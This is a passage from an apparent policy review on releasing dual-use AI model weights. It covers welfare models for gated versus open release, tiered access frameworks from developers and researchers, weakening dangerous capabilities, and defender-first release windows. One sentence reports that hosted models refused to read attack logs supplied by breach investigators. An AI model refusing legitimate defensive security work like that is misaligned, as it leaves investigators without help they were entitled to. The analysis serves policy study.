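| Finding and fixing software flaws | For sorting reports and drafting patches, probably; for finding the flaws that the newest models can find, no | Reasoning from the tasks involved |
| Interpretability and repeatable experiments | Mostly yes | Useful studies on small or older models |
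| Studying new dangerous behaviour | No, but vetted access can replace open weights | The METR and Redwood investigation |
| Privacy and offline use | Yes for routine work; less so for difficult decisions | The benefit comes from running the model locally, whatever its age |
| Lower prices | For routine work, yes; for the most demanding work, no | Open models already lead only at low and middling prices |
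| Small languages and specialised trades | Mostly yes | Users can keep adapting an older model; direct comparisons would settle it |
| Frontier science | No, but vetted access can replace most of the benefit | The judgement of particle theorists, not a controlled test |

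## Weighing the options in a welfare model

In July 2026, Commey published a welfare model for weighing the benefits of open weights against the harms. It adds up the benefits and harms of four ways of releasing a dual-use AI model, one that helps both attackers and defenders, and ranks the totals. Commey invented the inputs, so the ranking is no guide to any actual release. The formulas are more useful because they show which facts would change the ranking.

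### The groups and the policies

Three groups might use the AI model: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and distributed defenders. The defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems.

The developer chooses one of four policies:

- permanent gated access
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with default safeguards
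- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

Commey's baseline acquisition rate, λ, is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The baseline value of q, the capability a group gains from the AI model or an adequate substitute, is 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, in arbitrary units.

The discount rate, ρ, is 0.35 a year, so a harm or benefit a year from now counts for about 70% as much as one today. At that rate, access to the AI model from today onwards is worth 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years.

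### Who gets a head start under restriction

Suppose a group finds a substitute after T years and keeps it. Its access from then on is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. Nobody knows T in advance, so Commey averages over every possible wait. With a constant acquisition rate, a wait of T years has probability density λe^(−λT). The average of e^(−ρT), taken over all waits from zero to infinity, is

∫ λe^(−λT) × e^(−ρT) dT = λ/(λ + ρ)

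Dividing by ρ gives the group's expected access under restriction:

λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]

Under restriction, a group's expected discounted years of access always rise with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries a discounted head start if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the baseline, adversaries can expect 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, a head start of about two months.

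A head start for adversaries is not enough to justify release. Publishing the weights would end that head start by giving both groups access for the full 2.86 years, so adversaries would gain too.

### How much capability release adds

A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. After t years of restriction, the probability that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). Release makes a difference only in that case, and the difference is then q. The expected capability that release adds by time t is therefore

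q × e^(−λt)

For one year at the baseline:

- sophisticated adversaries gain 1.10 × e^(−0.95), or about 0.43
- defenders gain 0.95 × e^(−0.70), or about 0.47

At one year, defenders gain slightly more from release because they are more likely to still be waiting for a substitute. Before about seven months, adversaries gain more, because few members of either group have found a substitute yet and the AI model is more useful to adversaries. Even at one year, release adds more harm than protection if a unit of capability does more than about 11% more harm in an adversary's hands than it prevents in a defender's.

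Commey gives a counterexample in which the difference is much larger. The AI model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), but adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. The expected wait is therefore five years for adversaries and eight months for defenders. After one year, release adds 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders, a ratio of 3.7. Something like this could happen if defenders could soon buy the capability in a commercial security product that criminals could neither buy nor copy.

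Adversaries who find substitutes faster than defenders can also gain more than defenders from release if the AI model is much more useful for attack. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much from the AI model. Release then adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders after a year.

Opportunistic adversaries barely look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full capability whenever it happens. A comparison that leaves them out makes release look safer than it is.

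### The speed at which release overtakes control

Faster adversaries weaken the case for gated access, since it prevents less of what they do. Commey calculates how fast adversaries must be before open weights become the better choice, using a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability.

Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Under gated access they still do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of it, because they eventually find substitutes. Let G be the amount by which gated access would beat open weights if these adversaries could never find one. Open weights are better when the harm that gating fails to prevent is greater than G:

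H × λ/(λ + ρ) > G

Writing θ for G/H and solving for λ gives the threshold:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Suppose H is 100 and G is 60. Then θ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.525 a year. The developer should publish the weights if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 23 months on average, and keep access gated if they would take longer.

The threshold exists only if θ is between 0 and 1. If opportunistic misuse added another 50 to the harm from publishing, G would be 110, more than all the harm sophisticated adversaries could do. Gated access would then be better even if every one of them already had a substitute. If instead the benefits of openness rose by 70, G would be −10, and open weights would be better even if adversaries could never find a substitute. In either case, a developer could choose without estimating how fast adversaries are.

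The threshold is lower when defenders are more productive, provided that open weights let more of them contribute. If their work reduced G from 60 to 40, publishing would be better whenever adversaries' expected wait was under about four years and three months.

In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights changes nothing for that state, so the choice depends on how release would affect everyone else. The developer should publish with safeguards if the yearly gain in defence and other benefits, minus the added opportunistic misuse, is greater than ρ times any one-time loss from release. A large increase in petty crime could therefore still justify keeping access gated.

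### The baseline totals

In the full model, harm is no longer proportional to capability, and a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate damage. Under gated access, Commey's formulas give a yearly harm of 0.46 when neither side has the capability, 0.49 when both have it, 0.12 when only defenders have it, and 1.24 when only sophisticated adversaries have it. Adversaries have it alone for about 16% of the discounted time, but this accounts for 35% of the harm from this contest.

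The table breaks the baseline totals into their parts, calculated from Commey's formulas and inputs. A higher total is better, and all four are negative because the harm exceeds the benefits counted.

| Policy | Access benefits | Harm from sophisticated adversaries, after defence | Opportunistic misuse | One-time losses and cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
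| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Gated access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Minimally restricted weights | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

Gated access nearly eliminates opportunistic misuse, but it scores lower than safeguarded open weights on access benefits and defence. Commey assumes that access benefits, which include privacy, competition and local control, are more than four times as large with safeguarded weights as with gated access. If the difference were half as large, gated access would score slightly higher overall than safeguarded weights.

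The defensive advantage depends on an assumption about reach, meaning how many different defenders can use the AI model. Commey sets reach at 1.00 for open weights and 0.18 for gated access. If wider reach added no protection, safeguarded weights would score −1.84 and gated access −1.55. The ranking therefore depends on how many of the extra users would fix something.

### When removable safeguards pay

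Safeguards can be worth including even though sophisticated adversaries remove them, because some opportunistic users will not bother to do so. Their net value depends on how much misuse they deter and how much they hinder honest work.

At the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, which reduces its yearly harm from 0.62 to 0.24. They also reduce defenders' capability by 13%, which adds about 0.08 a year to the harm from sophisticated adversaries, and they lower access benefits by 0.06 a year. The 0.38 reduction in harm from opportunistic misuse is much larger than these two losses, which total about 0.14. Commey also assumes a smaller one-time loss for safeguarded weights. With everything else unchanged, safeguards would be worthwhile even if they deterred only 14% of opportunistic misuse.

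Safeguards would have to deter at least about 42% for open weights to score as well as gated access. A developer whose safeguards deter 30% should include them if it publishes, but on these numbers it should not publish yet.

The 62% figure looks optimistic. Commey treats deterrence as constant, but it is likely to fall in the months after a release as uncensored copies spread. A developer could estimate deterrence by giving ordinary users a harmless task that the safeguards block, then counting how many give up and how many find an uncensored copy.

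### What happens when the inputs change

Commey tested the ranking at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights ranked first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, gated access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

These percentages measure how much of the tested range favours each policy. Nobody knows where in that range a real AI model lies, so the percentages can't be read as probabilities, such as a 44% chance that safeguarded open weights are right for the next release. Many wins were also narrow, with the window leading by less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins.

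The more informative result is how the wins for gated access change with each input. Commey divided each input's range into quarters.

| Input | Gated access wins, lowest quarter | Gated access wins, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses from a failure of the gated system | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Adversaries' acquisition rate relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

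Opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access make more difference than the last row, which Commey's title, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, refers to. A developer with limited time for research should first find out how many new attackers a release would create. The acquisition rates of states and organised criminals are harder to measure and, on these inputs, less likely to change the decision.

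The choice of ranges matters as much as any single input. Gated access ranked first at only 7.7% of points when Commey narrowed all thirteen ranges, but at 32.3% when Commey widened them beyond the original ranges, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. An advocate of either policy could choose plausible-looking ranges and report a favourable result.

Commey also tested what happens when people need time to put published weights to use. Defenders and sophisticated adversaries download the files on the same day, but one group may take months longer to build them into working tools. Immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders were faster at this than the adversaries. Many hospitals and small companies would probably be slower, since they have to test new software before relying on it.

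### Weaknesses of the model

The welfare model is least suited to catastrophic risk. Commey treats the irreversibility of open weights as a one-time expected loss, set at 0.38 for the safeguarded version. That equals about seven months of opportunistic misuse at the unrestricted rate, which might be reasonable for an AI model that helps with fraud but is hard to defend for one that could help someone start a pandemic. With the other inputs at their baseline values, gated access becomes the best of the four policies only when this loss exceeds about 1.17, but the widest range Commey tested stops at 0.90. The simulation therefore mostly leaves out the possibility that a release could cause a much larger disaster.

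The discount rate makes this worse. At 0.35 a year, a harm five years away counts for about 17% as much as the same harm today, yet the main worry about irreversible release is that the files will remain available for years. Commey kept this rate fixed in all the simulations.

Commey also assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or none. But AISI found that an open-weight model could match a gated one through the first third of a simulated attack and then stall. Commey acknowledges that partial substitutes would require a more complicated welfare model. Until someone builds one, an analyst could run the calculation separately for each stage of an attack.

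The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, a rival's open release could give both groups a substitute on the same day. That would shorten the time when only adversaries have the capability, which is the most harmful state in the calculation. The independence assumption therefore makes gated access look worse than it should.

Commey's model also has no separate term for the information lost when users leave a monitored service for a private substitute, where they are harder to watch. Adding one could weaken the case for gated access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that restrictions may reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion.

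Commey is the sole author of the preprint and used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to develop the manuscript and code. The code is public and the baseline totals follow from the published formulas, so the invented inputs are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including both acquisition rates, the harm from attackers who need easy access, and how often a gate blocks honest defenders.

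### Other formal treatments

Most other formal models of openness study either security or economics. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a security race between attackers who try to exploit software flaws and defenders who try to fix them. The developer can release the AI model publicly, give only defenders access for a period, or withhold it from both sides. An attacker needs to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it.

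Giving both sides a better AI model does little for defence because the defender has more steps. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, while defenders' welfare barely changed. Giving Mythos to defenders alone reduced attacks to 0.26 per round and improved their welfare by more than a quarter. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80–95% of simulations, depending on which generation of model the developer was releasing.

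Those figures also depend on judgement. The researchers got the success rates for each step from a panel of five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1. They also assume that attackers remain one generation behind until public release. But at Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute during the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues calculate for Mythos.

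The two models differ on what happens when everyone has the same AI model. In Commey's, open weights bring in enough extra defenders to outweigh the help they give sophisticated adversaries. In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders with equal access still have the longer list of tasks and no extra people to do them. Researchers could test this by recording, after a major open-weight release, how quickly organisations install fixes found with the released model and how quickly attackers exploit the flaws those fixes address.

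In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a developer that sets both the price and the degree of openness of its AI model. Openness makes the AI model easier for a business customer to adapt, but also makes it easier for that customer to move to a rival later. Xu and colleagues find that requiring full openness can reduce total welfare. A developer that had kept its price low to build a lasting relationship may raise it once it expects to lose the customer anyway, and the customer then invests less in adapting the AI model. This result can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

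*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator that penalises developers for falling short of an official standard of openness. The better the AI model, the more its developer earns by keeping it closed, so the developer of a strong model may pay the penalty without making the model any more open.

Neither economic model includes misuse. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Their results can help predict how developers would respond to a rule, but they cannot show whether a dangerous AI model should be open.

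### Why developers can err in either direction

A developer weighs its own profit and the share of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose gated access would earn a developer $30 million more than open weights, while open weights would prevent $100 million of damage to other people. If the developer would pay for 10% of that damage, releasing the weights saves it only $10 million, so it chooses gated access. Much of the extra $30 million may be money its customers would otherwise have kept.

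The developer can make the opposite mistake with the same numbers. If open weights would earn it $30 million more but cause $100 million of additional damage, of which it bears $10 million, it still comes out $20 million ahead and publishes the weights. In both cases, it would make the better choice for society only if it bore more than 30% of the damage.

Each policy has commercial advantages. Commey points out that gated access protects subscription income and gives the developer data about its users, whether or not it improves security. Open weights can attract users, make the developer's design a technical standard, or undercut a competitor that sells something similar. A cloud company can profit under either policy by renting out the computers that run the model.

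A developer's position in the market affects which of these attractions is stronger. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) predicts that a larger quality lead over open rivals makes a company more likely to keep its model closed, and Qiu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The companies with the most capable models therefore have a commercial reason to gate them even if they are harmless. Companies further behind have a reason to publish theirs, which may also be dangerous by the time they match last year's leaders.

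A change of policy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then offered Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own apps and an API. Concern about misuse or a wish to charge for a better product could explain that decision. An outsider would need to see the company's safety tests and sales forecasts to tell these motives apart.

The timing of public release creates another conflict. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, a developer loses money each week it delays public release, so it may end the defenders' period of exclusive access too soon. A developer that earns more from gated access may instead keep the restriction in place after defenders have finished their work.

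Making developers pay for more of the damage would correct only some of these errors. The victim of an attack may be able to sue the developer whose model helped the attacker, but a hospital would find it much harder to sue a developer for withholding a model that might have let it stop an attack. Stricter liability would therefore discourage dangerous releases but could also encourage developers to withhold models that would do more good than harm.

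## Setting the form of access by level of hazard

After estimating a model's hazard, the available substitutes and the benefits of openness, a developer still has to decide what form of access to offer. Several published schemes sort models into levels and assign a form of access to each. They differ mainly in who sorts the models and in how much credit a developer gets for safeguards that users can remove.

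### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.AI published a scheme in November 2026 in which assessment starts before training. Tse and colleagues want the developer to estimate how dangerous the finished model would be without its safeguards, because nobody can revise its size or training data after publication. After training, the developer compares the model with the best gated models to decide how thoroughly to test it. A model well below them gets a simplified evaluation, one at their level gets standardised tests, and one that exceeds them gets the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release.

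Testers then alter the model to find its most harmful version and compare the results with two sets of limits, yellow lines that serve as early warnings and red lines that mark unacceptable outcomes. Both sets come from a companion framework for frontier models in general. The red lines cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. The developer uses the results to place the model in one of three zones.

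| Zone | What puts a model there | Access that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Open weights, with documentation and a way for users to report problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the sites that host the model | Staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, or an API while the developer evaluates the weights |
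| Red | The model crosses a red line | No release until a new evaluation |

A developer can add safeguards and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable. For a gated model, these safeguards can include identity checks, filters and oversight of customers. None of these works once someone has downloaded the weights, so a yellow model can become green only if the protection inside its weights is durable or society's defences improve. The developer should retest after any material change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release. A model that passed as a hosted service therefore needs a new assessment before anyone publishes its weights.

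Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of yellow-zone treatment. Vetted security partners tested it first, then a wider group got access, and Z.AI published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Ding and Anderson add that Z.AI warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026.

The final classification depends on the developer's judgement, so a company that profits from openness has a reason to classify a borderline model as green.

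Basing the depth of testing on distance from the frontier also means that, if gated models keep improving, a model as dangerous as today's best will qualify for a simplified evaluation in a few years. The red lines would still apply to it, but a simplified evaluation might not reveal that it had crossed one. A developer could avoid this by running the full tests on any model that reaches a fixed level of ability, however far ahead the frontier has moved.

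### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, but they want AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, to set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology. The institutes would assess what a model can do in specific threat scenarios. The developer would then have to show that release was safe enough, perhaps through a safety case, which sets out precise safety claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two.

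Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a hazard threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it after a check, much as approved scientists get access to medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would not release the model, even if most of the world then had to do without it.

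Özcan and colleagues do not propose numerical thresholds, and experts can disagree about where to set them even when they agree on the facts. The US National Academies and RAND both reported in 2025 that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and mentioned language models only briefly, while RAND tested language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Özcan and colleagues observe that the National Academies' account supports continued monitoring, while RAND's supports early prevention.

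The two schemes could differ on a risky model with great scientific value. Özcan and colleagues make scientific benefit a condition of the verified download. Tse and colleagues set the zone by risk alone, and the developer considers benefits only when choosing among the forms of access the zone allows. Both schemes include downloads for approved users, although such files can leak quickly, as Meta's first LLaMA model did.

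### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach, but in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it.

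OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the document that accompanied its open-weight release, treats published weights as a separate problem because the company cannot add safeguards or revoke access later. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared a maliciously fine-tuned version of the model with the High threshold. By the same reasoning, a model whose altered version reached High should stay gated until developers have safeguards that survive fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the company's protections as alignment training, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A downloaded model would lack most of these.

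Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers open release explicitly, as one of five forms of deployment. Meta first rates a model without its safeguards:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified.
- **High:** deploying the model could substantially contribute to one.
- **Critical:** continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could make one possible that otherwise would not be, and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of deployment.

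Meta deploys a High or Critical model only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. It judges the risk for the planned form of deployment, so a model could qualify for release as a hosted service but not as a download. Meta also promises to update its published risk report when it releases the weights of a closed model. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta's framework allows this only if the company first judges that the downloaded model's risk is moderate or lower.

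The two companies also treat competitors' models differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after OpenAI concludes that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta instead asks whether someone could cause the same catastrophe without any general-purpose AI. Its baseline stays fixed when competitors publish stronger models, which makes a series of small increases in risk harder to miss.

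Anthropic sells only gated models, so its thresholds determine how strongly it protects weights and restricts use. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links levels of dangerous capability to protection against weight theft, and calls for a safety case before general release. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so a safety case for a dangerous Gemma model could not rely on filters on Google's servers.

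Companies that set separate thresholds can reach inconsistent results. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4 potentially dangerous for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025, while DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, outscored it on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, so R1 may still have been less dangerous, but the two companies had no common test that could have shown whether it was.

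### Splitting or weakening the dangerous capability

A model can be dangerous at hacking and harmless at translation, so a developer need not apply the strictest form of access to everything it does. OpenAI split access this way for GPT-6 Astra. It announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The version OpenAI released to the public that month refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

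Anthropic does much the same with Fable and Mythos. Splitting access this way lets programmers and translators use nearly all of a powerful model's capabilities, but it depends on filters that can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. That is difficult in security work, where hosted models refused to read the attack logs that Hugging Face's investigators gave them. Splitting access also doesn't make the weights less hazardous. A thief who stole Astra's weights could use everything the model can do, and OpenAI could not release the public version's weights without exposing the restricted capabilities.

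A developer that wants to publish weights can instead weaken the dangerous capability before release. Tencent did this with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report that recent Chinese models have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones, and that the changes followed China's proposed ban on exporting AI tools for cyberattacks. The developers may therefore have been trying to meet the expected export rule, which could be stricter or looser than a threshold based on hazard.

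An assessor should judge a weakened model by the abilities an attacker can restore. Suppose a model completes 60% of test attacks before it is weakened and 25% afterwards, but a skilled developer can restore it to 55% with $2,000 of fine-tuning. The assessor should classify it at 55%, because the restored copy could spread. If restoring the ability took millions of dollars and private data, 25% would be a fair figure for all but well-resourced actors. The assessor should also test how well the model still does defensive work. If it used to repair 70% of the flaws it was shown and now repairs only 40%, it has lost much of what defenders wanted from it.

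Alibaba avoided this uncertainty by releasing its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This prevents anyone from fine-tuning the full model back to its original strength on a private machine, but it also prevents people from using it there for confidential work.

### Classifying three invented models

This example applies Tse and colleagues' zones to three models. The models, their test results and the positions of the lines are all invented. For cyber, the yellow line is the ability to take over an ordinary company network, and the red line is the ability OpenAI calls Critical. For biology, the red line is the ability to enable novices to complete laboratory work that would otherwise need an expert.

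| Step | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare with the frontier | Far below it in every field | Level on cyber with the best model that anyone can buy | Ahead of it on biology |
| 2. Choose the depth of testing | Simplified evaluation | Standardised tests | Most intensive tests and an outside audit |
| 3. Test the worst altered version | No better than models already free to download | Takes over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but needs human help against well-protected systems | 4 of 20 novices complete a harmless stand-in for weapons work, compared with 0 of 20 without the model |
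| 4. Ask who could use it | Anyone with a good laptop | Teams that can rent 64 specialised chips | Anyone who can rent one server |
| 5. Judge society's defences | Adequate | Many organisations take months to install fixes | DNA screening has gaps, and a vaccine would take months |
| 6. Identify the line crossed | None | Yellow | Red |
| 7. Set the zone and access | Green: open weights | Yellow: hosted access with cyber filters, and vetted access for defenders | Red: no release |

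Model A looks like an easy case only because its developer checked every field. A small model trained on virology papers could be far less capable than frontier models overall and still be dangerous in biology. A simplified evaluation should therefore include at least a brief test of each serious hazard.

Model B's rating depends most on judgement. If an equally capable open model already existed, Model B's marginal risk would be small and the assessor might move it to green. If Model B could do what Astra does without filters, it would cross the red line. An assessor who thought most organisations would install fixes within weeks might also choose green, and could defend that choice under the same scheme.

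Model C's developer could try removing the dangerous material from the training data and retraining the model. It could also apply to offer a hosted version with strict biology filters, since Tse and colleagues accept a higher threshold for gated models. That version would need its own assessment, including how long it takes experts to get past the filters.

### Whether to restrict before harm occurs

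In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the US Commerce Department, considered restricting open weights in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a report. The agency compared restriction with monitoring the risks and promoting openness. Restriction might keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, but it would hinder safety research and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. A threshold based on size would also miss some serious harms, because people were already making sexual images of children with models well below the 10 billion parameters that the government used to define a powerful model.

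The NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models by collecting evidence about them, and build the capacity to respond, including with restrictions if the risks became unacceptable. The agency expected this to require significant public investment and to impose costs on companies, especially small ones.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report, and federal policy moved towards promoting openness. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* praises his AI Action Plan for emphasising that open-weight models can strengthen American leadership and support research. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights by September 2026 and decided against it. Some monitoring continues, since CAISI helped test Kimi K3 that summer.

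AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for allowing open models at the frontier by default. It objects to American developers' emerging habit of publishing older or weaker models while keeping their best ones gated. On this view, a government should restrict a model only when the evidence makes it confident that the model poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Others can take some of those measures. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA can refuse dangerous orders.

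The essay also argues that thresholds hurt open developers most. A gated developer can meet its legal duties by monitoring customers, while an open developer may face liability for the actions of users it cannot monitor. If the best models stay gated, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential tools from a few companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". It accepts, however, that governments could require outside testing before release and a written explanation of the decision.

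Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Society may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its developer has published the weights. The essay compares AI with food and electricity, which governments would not restrict without compelling evidence. But nobody can recall published weights the way a regulator can recall contaminated food or disconnect a faulty supply.

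In August 2025, the essay claimed that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is no longer credible in cybersecurity, given OpenAI's findings about Astra and the ARTEX campaign, although neither case shows that the advantage came from open weights. The claim holds up better in biology.

The essay is therefore most persuasive about models with free equivalents, where a restriction would burden honest users and hardly slow attackers, and much less persuasive about the first model to cross a red line. The disagreement would be hardest if every frontier model crossed one. Özcan and colleagues would accept that most people might then have no access to the best models, while the essay treats dependence on a few companies as a serious harm in itself.

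### Errors near a threshold and the burden of proof

No test measures a model's ability exactly, so a developer needs a margin of safety. Suppose the red line is a score of 60, the test has a standard error of 4 points, and a model scores 57. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the developer has no other information, there is about a 23% chance that the model's true level is above the line.

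Whether 23% is too high depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the line, *H* the harm from publishing it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding it if it is not. Publishing is better when

p × H < (1 − p) × B, or p < B/(B + H)

If *H* is 20 times *B*, the developer should publish the weights only when *p* is below 4.8%, which requires a score of about 53 or less. With gated access, the developer can correct a mistake, so the harm might be only twice the lost benefit. The limit on *p* would then be 33%, and a score of 58 would be low enough. The same red line therefore leads to different cut-offs for the two forms of access, even before the assessor considers who else might use an open model.

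Test scores are also more likely to be too low than too high, because testers rarely draw out everything a model can do. If better tools usually add five points, the developer should add five points to the score before comparing it with the cut-off. The developer should also publish every result, because repeated testing gives a model more chances to score low. A model with a true level of 62 has about a 1.5% chance of scoring below 53.3 on one test, but about a 14% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tests.

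OpenAI had to act under this kind of uncertainty in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After further evaluations, it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have treated Astra as a less dangerous model for more than three weeks.

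The biology trial of Model C shows why the burden of proof matters. Four of 20 novices succeeded with the model and none of 20 without it. If those four would have succeeded anyway, there was about a 5.3% chance that all of them would be in the group with the model. A government that had to prove harm at the usual 5% standard would narrowly fail, and the developer could publish the weights.

Making the developer prove safety can be just as unreasonable. Even if all 20 novices with the model had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 1%, the developer would need to test about 300 novices and see all of them fail. Few developers could afford such a trial for every model, and requiring one would keep many harmless models gated.

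A workable rule would shift the burden of proof as evidence of hazard grows. Below the yellow line, anyone who wanted to restrict a model would have to justify it. Above it, the developer would have to make a safety case to an outside body, which would decide in advance how much evidence was enough. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a similar role for outside evaluators. American developers would get protection from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security, and in return would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute concedes that few models may be both safe enough to publish and good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

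## Deciding when to release: early access for defenders and staged weights

A model that is too dangerous to publish now may be safe enough in a year, if defenders spend the year repairing their systems. A developer can therefore give vetted defenders access first, open a hosted service to the public later, and publish the weights last. Everyone outside the first group loses some of the model's benefits while they wait, so the developer should estimate how much protection the delay is likely to provide.

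### What a head start must achieve

In a defender-first window, the defenders have to finish their work before the weights become public and before adversaries find a substitute elsewhere. After either event, attackers can exploit whatever is still unrepaired. Commey gives the probability that a selected defender finishes in time:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

- μ is the deployment rate, or how fast a defender who has the model turns it into working protection. On average this takes 1/μ years.
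- λ is the adversaries' acquisition rate.
- τ is the length of the window in years.

The first factor is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversaries find a substitute if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either the defender or the adversaries succeed before the window closes.

At Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about 13. A one-year window works with probability 0.725 × 0.968, or about 0.70. The probability is 0.42 for a three-month window and 0.72 for a two-year window, so the second year adds only about 0.02.

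Now suppose μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window works with probability 0.111 × 0.989, or about 0.11, and even an endless window could not raise this above one in nine. Both developers could truthfully announce a one-year head start for defenders, but only the first developer's window would do much good.

These rates are invented, and the formula describes one typical defender. It leaves out patches that don't work and selected users who leak the model. Protection also depends on how much of the exposed software the selected defenders look after. If they look after half, a 70% chance of finishing in time protects about 35% of the exposed software on average.

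### What the developer can learn by waiting

Delaying release can be useful even if defenders have nothing to repair, because the developer may discover that the model is more dangerous than expected. The developer can act on that discovery only while the weights are private. The rule below shows when waiting is worthwhile. The rule is an illustration rather than a published result, and its numbers are invented.

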